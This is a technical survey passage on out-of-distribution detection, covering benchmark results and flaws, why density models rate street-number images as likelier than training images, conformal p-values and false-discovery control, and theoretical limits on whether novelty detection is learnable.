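In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set common rules for comparing detectors. For small images, they divided the foreign sets into near and far by content. If the familiar classes are the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, other objects are near, and digits or textures are far. For ImageNet, they grouped the sets by how hard the images had been to detect. None of the nearly 40 methods they tested was best on every dataset. All of them performed poorly on a stricter version of the test, in which the detector must also accept familiar objects in unusual conditions, like the cartoon cat.

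Scores are much higher with newer classifiers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large image classifier. The table gives the best result for each foreign set. The first five sets are the ones OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, and the last is the paper's own.

| Foreign images | Group | AUROC (%) | FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 92.7 | 33.1 |
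| NINCO | near | 96.7 | 16.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| Textures | far | 94.1 | 21.2 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 98.8 | 5.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | new | 84.2 | 65.0 |

The average AUROC is 94.7% over the near OpenOOD sets and 97.6% over the far ones. In Linderman and colleagues' tests with an older network, the relative Mahalanobis score reached 80.0% and 92.6%. However, the newer figures are higher than a user could expect, because they use the best of 21 detectors for each set, chosen after seeing the results. EVA02-L had also trained on the larger ImageNet collection from which SSB-hard takes its classes, so many of those classes weren't new to it.

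Vision-language detectors show the same gap between near and far inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP, an early and fairly small vision-language model, reports an AUROC of 84.2% on the near set NINCO and 96.7% on the far set Textures. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its method gets 91.8% on the objects of CIFAR-100 but separates handwritten digits perfectly, so the easiest far tests no longer distinguish good detectors from very good ones.

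(OpenOOD's own FPR@95 figures need care. The benchmark counts foreign inputs as the positive class, so its figures give the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones.)

### Faults in the test sets

Some foreign sets contain pictures of familiar classes. A detector is right to accept such a picture, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Such mislabelled pictures may partly explain why EVA02-L does worse on Textures, a far set, than on NINCO, whose makers checked every image. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled cleaned samples from 11 popular foreign sets, the best FPR@95 was 12.2%.

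The sets of familiar images contain errors too, and Rozumnyi and colleagues built their new test set from these errors. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a definite class. Annotators found that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". Another 962 show a familiar class, and the annotators couldn't decide on the remaining 980. So at least 1.3% of the images that benchmarks treated as familiar show something outside the classes, and detectors were penalised for flagging them.

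The 655 images are hard by construction, because people had once accepted each of them as a member of a familiar class. All eight ordinary classifiers had an FPR@95 of at least 64%. The results for vision-language models depended mainly on the negative labels. Averaged over eight models, FPR@95 was 74.6% with labels from a general dictionary and 58.6% when a language model listed 20 close lookalikes for each familiar class. It fell to 13.8% with the correct names of the foreign objects. These models' features can therefore separate most of the images, but only if the user already knows what the foreign objects are.

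A less obvious fault comes from tuning. Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, and benchmarks provide foreign images for this purpose. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured what detectors learn from those images. They fitted each detector in two ways, either with half of the foreign set it would be tested on or with other foreign sets only, and tested both versions on the same held-out images. The table gives average AUROC over 11 ImageNet and six CIFAR-100 classifiers.

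| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Weights on 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights on all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The detector with no fitted settings compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all the classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from most others, so its variance is high. Fitting all the features seems to add nearly 14 points on CIFAR-100. It lowers the result by six points on a foreign set not used in the fitting, because much of what the detector learned was how to recognise one particular dataset.

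The usual check, which holds back some images from the same foreign set, can't expose this inflation. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set, so the benchmark's normal procedure is safe for very simple detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports a related problem, that rankings of vision-language detectors do not transfer.

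### Why street numbers looked more probable than the training images

All the scores so far depend on a classifier or on labels. A model of p(x), the density of the inputs, seems a more direct route, because one could simply refuse any input with a low density. Some neural networks compute this density exactly. A normalising flow applies an invertible function g that turns each image into a point with a simple density p_z, usually Gaussian:

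log p(x) = log p_z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported densities in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the typical house number had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as the typical CIFAR-10 test image.

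Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake, and so did models trained on images of clothing when tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities. Images of a single colour got the highest densities.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of this to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the familiar images. A simple Gaussian model shows the effect. If it has variance σ² for each pixel value, and foreign images have the same mean but a smaller variance τ², their average log density is higher by

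(σ² − τ²) / 2σ² per pixel value.

With half the standard deviation, the gain is 0.375 per value, or 1,152 over a whole image if the values are independent. When Nalisnick and colleagues greyed images, which shrinks their variance, the densities rose as predicted.

They also averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained flows, and the result hardly changed. This suggests that averaging over models, as a Bayesian would, isn't enough to correct the density. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead proposes using uncertainty about the generative model's parameters to flag unfamiliar inputs, on the grounds that a single best-fitting density model deserves no more trust on such inputs than a single best-fitting classifier. The five-flow experiment doesn't test this proposal, because the average likelihood can stay high while the individual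 flows disagree.

### Is the model at fault?

One explanation is that the flows learned the wrong density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that nobody would expect a house number to turn up among CIFAR-10 images, even after infinitely many draws. If so, the supports of the two distributions don't overlap, a house number has zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and a model that learned that distribution exactly would separate the datasets perfectly.

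A tiny error in the model's probabilities is enough to spoil this. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 100 foreign ones. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones, spread evenly. Each foreign image then has probability 10⁻⁶ and each familiar image has slightly less, so the model ranks every foreign image as more familiar than every familiar one. Its average log probability on familiar images changes only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and it generates a foreign image about once in 10,000 samples. Neither the usual measure of fit nor a look at its samples would reveal the problem.

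Other papers trace the problem to related faults in the model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points to misspecification and gives the example of a fitted Gaussian whose density is highest at zero, a highly atypical value in the real data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the high densities mainly to optimisation, and finds that a plain Gaussian with a full covariance matrix is highly competitive with modern generative models at detection.

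The best evidence for this explanation comes from retraining. Zhang and colleagues report that one can push down a model's density on foreign images during training without making it fit the familiar images any worse. Good solutions therefore exist within the same model family, but ordinary training doesn't find them. (Retraining of this kind does need foreign images to push down.)

### Or is density the wrong quantity?

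Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density can mislead, because it depends on the coordinates used to represent the input. For example, if an input x has a standard Gaussian distribution, its density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.054 at x = 2, so 2 looks stranger. Suppose we record tanh(x) instead, which compresses large values but loses no information. The density of tanh(x) is the density of x divided by the slope of tanh, which is 1 at x = 0 and 0.071 at x = 2. The new densities are 0.40 and 0.76, so 0 now looks stranger.

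Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, say as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can still swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly while leaving the distribution unchanged.

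They also give an example with ordinary pixels, most of which are shades of near-black and about one in a thousand of which is white. The dark pixels are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times as large as the white ones, so the two kinds have the same density, even though a person would call the white ones anomalies.

Li and colleagues make a similar point about categories. If a dataset has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common, a model of breeds makes any particular dog 100 times less probable than any particular cat. These probabilities are correct for breeds, but they don't help detect an unfamiliar input such as an airplane.

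One popular fix is to test whether an input's density is typical, rather than whether it is high. In a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but almost no samples fall near it because that region has so little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore flags inputs whose log density is unusually far above or below the average. This handles many of the failures that Nalisnick and colleagues found, but results on the same pair of datasets vary drastically between generative models.

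Zhang and colleagues call the choice of typical set arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, yet that sequence isn't typical. Replacing any one sequence in the typical set with all heads would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. They suggest that typicality tests work because the tests happen to correct the model's errors. Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on which property one measures. For example, a point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has an abnormal distance from the centre but a normal average coordinate.

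Zhang and colleagues also answer the argument from coordinates. Zero density remains zero in any coordinates, so if the supports don't overlap, no change of coordinates can give a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the supports overlap, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their assumption is untestable. In practice Le Lan and Dinh have the stronger case, because the models people use give every image a positive density. A detector then compares positive numbers, and their order depends on the coordinates whether or not the true density is zero.

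Dividing p(x) by a background density p_b(x), which describes where anomalies might lie, avoids the problem. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. With a Gaussian background of standard deviation 3, the ratio in the tanh example is 3.0 at 0 and 0.51 at 2 under both ways of recording the input. Le Lan and Dinh call the choice of background an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

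The Dirichlet process mixture already works this way, with its prior on new clusters as the background. Changing the coordinates doesn't change its novelty probability, provided the modeller converts the prior along with the data. The prior determines what counts as new, which is a fair objection, but a detector that uses density alone relies on the same kind of choice, left unstated.

### The charge that these methods answer another question

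Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because none of these methods estimates the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A score based on logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to give. A distance measures how unusual the input is in the features that helped to tell the familiar classes apart.

They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

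On ImageNet, they separated two sources of error. For each foreign set, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign features, as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based detector. They attributed its errors to features that don't distinguish the images. They also restricted the Mahalanobis score to the combinations of features that worked best against that foreign set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

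Logit scores can misidentify familiar images as unfamiliar, and vice versa. Many familiar ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers rightly give them low confidence. Logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these photographs from foreign images. Classifiers were also often confident about pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class. Such confident mistakes explain why logit scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

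Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on unusual images of familiar objects, an effect that detection benchmarks don't measure. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a large set of outliers. It became better at detecting most classes outside CIFAR-10, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But its accuracy on familiar objects under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy images, fell by over 10%, because learning to be unsure about outliers also made it unsure about unusual images of the classes it knew.

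An extra class for "anything else" had a similar weakness. One model was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

Scale reduces these errors slowly. The largest model compared, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had a minimum error of over 5% on a hard test set whose unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones, because some inputs from the two groups had indistinguishable features. The best practical detector had a higher error than this minimum.

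They make their case against densities with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data come from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data come from N(2, 1). A model N(μ, 1) flags inputs far from μ, because those have low density. Let X be a familiar input and Y a foreign one. The detector ranks the pair correctly when |Y − μ| > |X − μ|, which is the same as

(Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) > 0

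Y − X and Y + X are independent Gaussians, each with mean 2 and variance 2. With the correct value μ = 0, each factor is positive with probability 0.921, so AUROC, the probability that both have the same sign, is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. As μ moves far to the left, the model fits the data worse, but the second factor, Y + X − 2μ, is almost always positive and AUROC rises towards 0.921, the upper limit for any μ. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between fit and detection in real data, where a mixture model of ImageNet features detected unfamiliar images better as they made it fit the familiar ones worse.

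### What defenders can reply

The Gaussian example depends on knowing that foreign inputs lie to the right. If they might equally come from N(−2, 1), the same calculation gives the following AUROCs.

| Centre of the model | Foreign data at 2 | Foreign data at −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| Far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

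The correct density is now the best choice on average. If users don't know where anomalies will come from, an accurate model of the familiar data is a reasonable choice, at least when the coordinates are sensible. Li and colleagues are right that it isn't the optimal detector for any particular kind of anomaly, but finding the optimal one requires information the user may not have.

Defenders can also say that a network with three classes is too easy an example to criticise. A model trained to recognise thousands of things needs features that separate dogs from cats, and Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection. Among 54 models, they found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better detectors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for text, that large language models are effective OOD detectors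 without fine-tuning.

Some of this improvement arises because pretraining leaves fewer things unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for models whose pretraining included the collection that supplied the foreign images. EVA02-L has the same advantage on ImageNet-OOD, a test set from that collection, where its best FPR@95 is 18.8%. This benefits users, since a model that has learned about airplanes is less likely to mistake one for a cat. But these results are weaker evidence about objects that were also missing from the pretraining data, and on the mislabelled photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the same network accepts 65% of foreign images.

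Examples of unfamiliar inputs are most clearly useful when people know what kind of shift to expect. A hospital about to replace a scanner can collect images from the new machine and train a detector to recognise them. In Lee and Kang's tests on ImageNet, a detector fitted to the foreign dataset it would face reached an AUROC of 98.9%, against 89.1% without fitting. Because the detector was fitted to the same source it was tested on, the higher figure is a fair estimate for the hospital, which will meet more images from the new scanner, but a misleading measure of novelty detection. Li and colleagues also accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent what the model will meet in use. They doubt that this is realistic for a self-driving car, because the unfamiliar things on the road are different each time.

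## Detection with guaranteed error rates, and what cannot be learned

None of the scores in the last section comes with a guaranteed error rate. A user can't tell from a Mahalanobis score of 16 how often familiar inputs score that high, and a Dirichlet process mixture's 8.8% chance of a new cluster is correct only if its prior is. Some researchers therefore trust only error rates that they can prove without assuming that a model is correct. They can prove limits on the rate of false alarms under fairly weak conditions. The rate of missed novelties is much harder to bound, and no algorithm can succeed at some versions of the task.

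### From a score to a p-value

The method of Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, works with any score and treats the model behind it as a black box. The user trains the detector on part of the familiar data and holds back the rest for calibration. The detector then scores the n calibration inputs and the new input x. If sᵢ is the score of calibration input i, and higher scores mean stranger inputs, the conformal p-value is

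p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and 4 of them are at least as high as the new input's score. Then p = 5/1000, or 0.005, so a detector that flags every input with a p-value up to 0.05 flags this one.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank and has a 5% chance of being among the highest 50. In general, a familiar input gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. The guarantee requires no prior and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it holds even if the scoring method is poor.

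### What a bounded false-alarm rate leaves open

A detector that scored every input at random would have the same guarantee, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it would catch 5% of novel inputs. A better score catches more, but how many more depends on the kind of novel input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a result of Zhang and colleagues that, for almost any single score, some other distribution of inputs produces scores distributed exactly like those of the familiar data. A detector using that score flags inputs from that distribution no more often than familiar ones.

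The guarantee also doesn't solve the earlier problem that most alarms can be false when novelties are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, and the detector catches 60% of novelties with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 60 of the 100 novel inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or 11%, are real, even though the guarantee holds.

Bates and colleagues show how to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a limit of 10%, the user sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values from one calibration set depend on each other, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within the limit.

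Under the stricter limit, the detector can miss almost all novelties. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so with a limit of 10% the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. With a perfect score, it finds all the novelties if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five. Hennhöfer and Preisach also found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novelties they find, because that share depends on how many novelties score higher than nearly all familiar inputs.

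### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that the guarantee describes an average, while the user wants to know about the input in hand. A p-value of 0.005 isn't the probability that the input is familiar. That probability depends on how common novel inputs are, and the familiar data don't provide that figure. If 10% of inputs were novel instead of 1%, the same detector's alarms would be right 57% of the time instead of 11%.

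The average can also hide large differences between kinds of familiar input. Suppose 90% of familiar photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the detector flags 1% of the daytime scenes but 41% of the night scenes. Its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but it is nearly useless for night scenes.

The basic guarantee from Bates and colleagues also averages over calibration sets. They admit that it therefore gives a researcher with one dataset very little information about how well the system will work. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for about 95% of calibration sets. With only 100 inputs and a 10% target, about one set in 18 gives a rate above 15%.

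Adjusted p-values solve this last problem because they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, say 90%. The adjustment roughly doubles the p-value in the example, from 0.005 to 0.010, so the detector misses more novelties. Calibrating day and night separately is a simple remedy for the night scenes, but it only helps with groups that somebody has thought of and has data for.

Conformal methods have no comparable remedy for the unknown share of novelties. Their defenders can answer that a Bayesian probability for a single case is only as reliable as its prior, which familiar data often can't check. A user can also combine the two approaches by taking a Bayesian novelty probability as the score and computing its conformal p-value. A bad prior may then cause missed novelties, but it can't raise the average false-alarm rate above the limit.

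### When the familiar inputs change

The guarantee fails if the familiar inputs a detector meets in use differ from the calibration data. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Detectors calibrated on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% had an average rate of 19.4% on familiar test data, because the spread of the features differed between the training and test data.

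If the change is a covariate shift and its size is known, weighting can restore the guarantee. Each calibration input gets a weight w, the ratio of its density in use to its density in calibration, and the p-value becomes

p(x) = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over inputs with sᵢ ≥ s(x)] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)]

Suppose night scenes make up 10% of familiar inputs in calibration but 50% in use. Each night scene has weight 5 and each day scene 0.56. If the 999 calibration inputs include 100 night scenes, and the four high scores and the new input are all night scenes, the p-value rises from 0.005 to 0.025. The new input looks less strange because high-scoring night scenes are now more common. Weighting also limits what the test can find, since no night scene can get a p-value below about 0.005, however strange it is.

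Like reweighting training examples, this method fails for inputs outside the support of the calibration data, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which deals with predicting labels, adds that the guarantee depends on two unverifiable assumptions: that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, and that the weights are correct. We can partially check these assumptions by comparing the scores of a few labelled examples from actual use with the weighted calibration scores. A clear mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but a match doesn't prove that both are true.

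Without labels, a user can't always tell harmless drift from the arrival of novelties. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations with identical data. Suppose 1,450 of 10,000 inputs look unusual. They may all be familiar inputs that have drifted, or 500 may be novel and the other 950 may be the 10% of familiar inputs that always look unusual. A detector that must keep false alarms to 10% of familiar inputs in the first case can flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450. In the second case it therefore catches at most 69% of the novelties on average, if nothing distinguishes them from the other unusual inputs.

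To adapt to change, some detectors store the inputs they flag and compare later inputs with them. Balachandran found that when novelties were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were in fact familiar, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. When only inputs that passed a test against a fixed set of familiar data were stored, at most about 11% of the stored inputs were familiar.

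*Learning to Test* (2026), which is about detecting instability in dynamical systems, shows that data alone cannot establish whether a system will stay stable in conditions outside the data's support. Two systems can behave identically in every condition for which there are data, while only one stays stable elsewhere. A test that uses only those data and a description of the new conditions cannot tell the systems apart, so if it raises a false alarm for the stable system 5% of the time, it detects the unstable one at most 5% of the time. Doing better requires an assumption about how behaviour in the old conditions relates to behaviour in the new ones.

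### Putting a bound on missed novelties

A guarantee about how many novel inputs a detector misses is possible if the user has data that include some novel inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of scientists who classify insects from freshwater samples. They have one set with only known species and a new, unlabelled sample that also includes unknown species. From experience, they can estimate the share π of the new sample that belongs to unknown species.

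Let F_known(s), F_new(s) and F_mix(s) be the shares of known insects, unknown insects and the whole new sample that score s or less. The new sample is a mixture, so

F_mix = (1 − π) F_known + π F_new

F_new = [F_mix − (1 − π) F_known] / π

The scientists can estimate everything on the right of the second line, although nobody has labelled any unknown insects. Suppose π is 10%, and 96% of the known insects and 86.9% of the new sample score below some threshold. Then F_new = (0.869 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1 = 0.05. An alarm at this threshold catches 95% of the unknown insects and wrongly flags 4% of the known ones. The method picks the highest threshold that meets the target for unknown insects, so a score that separates known from unknown insects poorly leads to more false alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

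Dividing by π magnifies sampling error. When π is 10%, an error that raised F_mix by one percentage point would raise the estimated share of missed insects from 5% to 15%. The theorem therefore requires a sample size that grows roughly with 1/π². To keep the error in the estimated share within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires about 315,000 insects in each of the two datasets when π is 10%, and about 35 million when π is 1%.

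The theorem is quite loose, and in simulations the method often did well with smaller samples than the theorem requires. With a target of 98% and 10,000 points in each dataset, it caught 97.5% of novelties when they made up a tenth of the mixture, and 93% when they made up a hundredth. With 100 points in each dataset, it caught only 71% when they made up a hundredth.

An upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee, provided that novelties tend to score higher than familiar inputs. But a loose bound causes more false alarms. If the scientists in the example used 20% as the bound, they would estimate the share of missed insects at 50% instead of 5% and lower the threshold unnecessarily. On standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found that overestimating π by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

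The guarantee also requires future novelties to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, although their share of the inputs can change. Liu and colleagues say that this requirement suits the insect survey but not an adversary, who can choose inputs unlike any seen before. The guarantee also doesn't cover the office-cleaning robot's first encounter with a pet, unless pets were already in its unlabelled data.

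### Learners that must be accurate or abstain

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework called "knows what it knows", in which a learner receives inputs one at a time. For each input, it must either give an accurate answer or abstain, and if it abstains, it receives the correct answer. The learner succeeds if the number of abstentions stays below a modest limit.

When the set of hypotheses is small and finite, a learner can learn in this way with few abstentions. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, replies when those hypotheses all agree, and otherwise abstains. The correct answer it receives after abstaining eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it abstains at most N − 1 times. With the ears rule and the snout rule, for example, it would abstain on a short-snouted animal with floppy ears, and the correct answer would eliminate one of the rules.

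Like the Bayesian approach, this method uses disagreement between hypotheses as the warning sign, and it can fail in the same way if the correct rule isn't in the set. But its hypotheses' prior weights don't matter.

Linear functions are cheap too, although there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the learner has to predict the total cost of a basket of apples and pears from unknown fixed prices. If it knows that one apple and one pear cost 3, it can price two of each but not one apple and two pears. A second basket with a different ratio of apples to pears settles both prices. With d kinds of fruit, d abstentions are enough, and the learner can then price a basket a thousand times larger than any it has seen. It can do so only because it assumes that there are no bulk discounts. (Noisy answers would require more abstentions.)

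Some simple families of functions can force the learner to abstain many times. Suppose that exactly one of a million codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict whether each code works. Each failed code eliminates only one possibility, so the learner may have to abstain 999,999 times. A learner that was allowed one mistake could predict "no" every time. If any function is possible, the learner must abstain on every new input, because the answers so far don't restrict the next one. A larger family makes a wrong answer less likely but can make the learner abstain far more often.

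*Open-Category Classification*, a post on classifiers that recognise the limits of their training, notes that no efficient algorithms of this kind are known for complex families such as neural networks. It also says the framework assumes inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, but the bounds above hold for any sequence of inputs.

### When detection is learnable at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) asks a more general question, whether any algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector. Fang and colleagues call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel, a domain. The algorithm may know which domains are possible, but not which one it faces. If a share π of inputs is novel, and we ignore mistakes among the familiar classes, the risk of a detector is

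risk = (1 − π) × share of familiar inputs flagged + π × share of novel inputs accepted

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's average risk approaches the lowest risk available in its family of detectors as the training data grow. The same rate of convergence must hold for every possible domain and every π.

When familiar and novel inputs overlap, an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can't always find the detector with the lowest risk. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and novel ones from 1 to 3. A detector that flags everything above 2 misses half the novel inputs, so its risk is π/2, where π is the share of inputs that are novel. A detector that flags everything above 1 wrongly flags half the familiar inputs, so its risk is (1 − π)/2. These risks are 0.45 and 0.05 when 90% of inputs are novel, and 0.05 and 0.45 when 10% are. The training data contain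 no information about π, so no algorithm can choose the better detector in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and novel inputs can have any distributions, detection isn't learnable for any family of detectors that don't all flag the same inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even if the supports of the familiar and novel distributions never overlap and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family's members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning theory, a learner with examples of both classes can succeed if this number is finite. The result applies when, for any given input, some detector in the family flags it, and the family's detectors can accept infinitely many inputs.

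*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri, strengthens this result by removing all limits on the family of detectors. If the algorithm knows only that the supports don't overlap, it can't guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π). When 1% of inputs are novel (π = 0.01), this bound is 0.99%, so the best worst-case guarantee is barely better than the 1% risk of accepting every input.

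Extra assumptions can restore learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between learning with a sample size fixed in advance and learning in which the algorithm keeps collecting data until it has enough, with no preset limit.

| Assumption, besides separate supports | Learnable with no advance limit? | Learnable with a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | If the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
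| One of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

When the gap between familiar inputs and novelties is known, a simple algorithm can draw a ball of that radius around each training input and accept whatever falls inside a ball. No novelty can fall inside, and false alarms become rarer as the balls fill the familiar region. The radius plays much the same role as a Gaussian process's length scale, and someone has to supply it, because familiar data don't show how close novelties can be.

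The number of balls needed can also be enormous. Five balls of radius 1 cover the range from 0 to 10, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of the same radius.

Convexity alone is not enough, because the data may lie on the edge of the region. If almost all familiar inputs lie on a circle, joining the training points gives a polygon inside the circle, and almost every new familiar input falls outside that polygon.

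Fang and colleagues found other cases where detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every novel distribution that might accompany it. For standard neural networks, if the familiar and novel distributions have separate supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the theorem is little help in practice.

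These results concern the worst case over all the domains an algorithm might face, so they don't contradict high benchmark scores. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as gaps between familiar and novel inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results even for AUROC, which measures only how well inputs are ranked and doesn't depend on π. The earlier Gaussian example shows why. With familiar data centred on 0, the best ranking for novelties centred on 2 is the worst for novelties centred on −2, and we can't tell from familiar data which kind will come.

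Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study the two-class version of the task, learning a category from its members alone. They find the exact condition under which a learner that must choose its answer from a given family of classifiers can succeed with a sample size fixed in advance. The family must have a finite VC dimension, and it must let the learner avoid accepting too much of the region that the training data leave undetermined.

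For any small share η, there must be a list of detectors that all fit the data, of which at most a share η accept any given input in that region. The length of the list must not depend on the sample. Intervals on a line meet this condition easily. If the familiar inputs are 2, 3 and 5, every interval that fits must contain everything from 2 to 5, and the learner can choose exactly that interval.

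Straight-line boundaries in the plane don't satisfy this condition, although they are among the easiest to learn from examples of both classes. If a million points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Suppose one point is novel and accounts for half of all inputs in use, while the others are familiar and equally common. After a thousand familiar examples, at least 999,000 points remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes the novel point from the other unseen ones. A learner given examples of both classes would almost certainly have seen the novel point within its first ten examples.

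## Whether a flexible model's error bars are right where there are data

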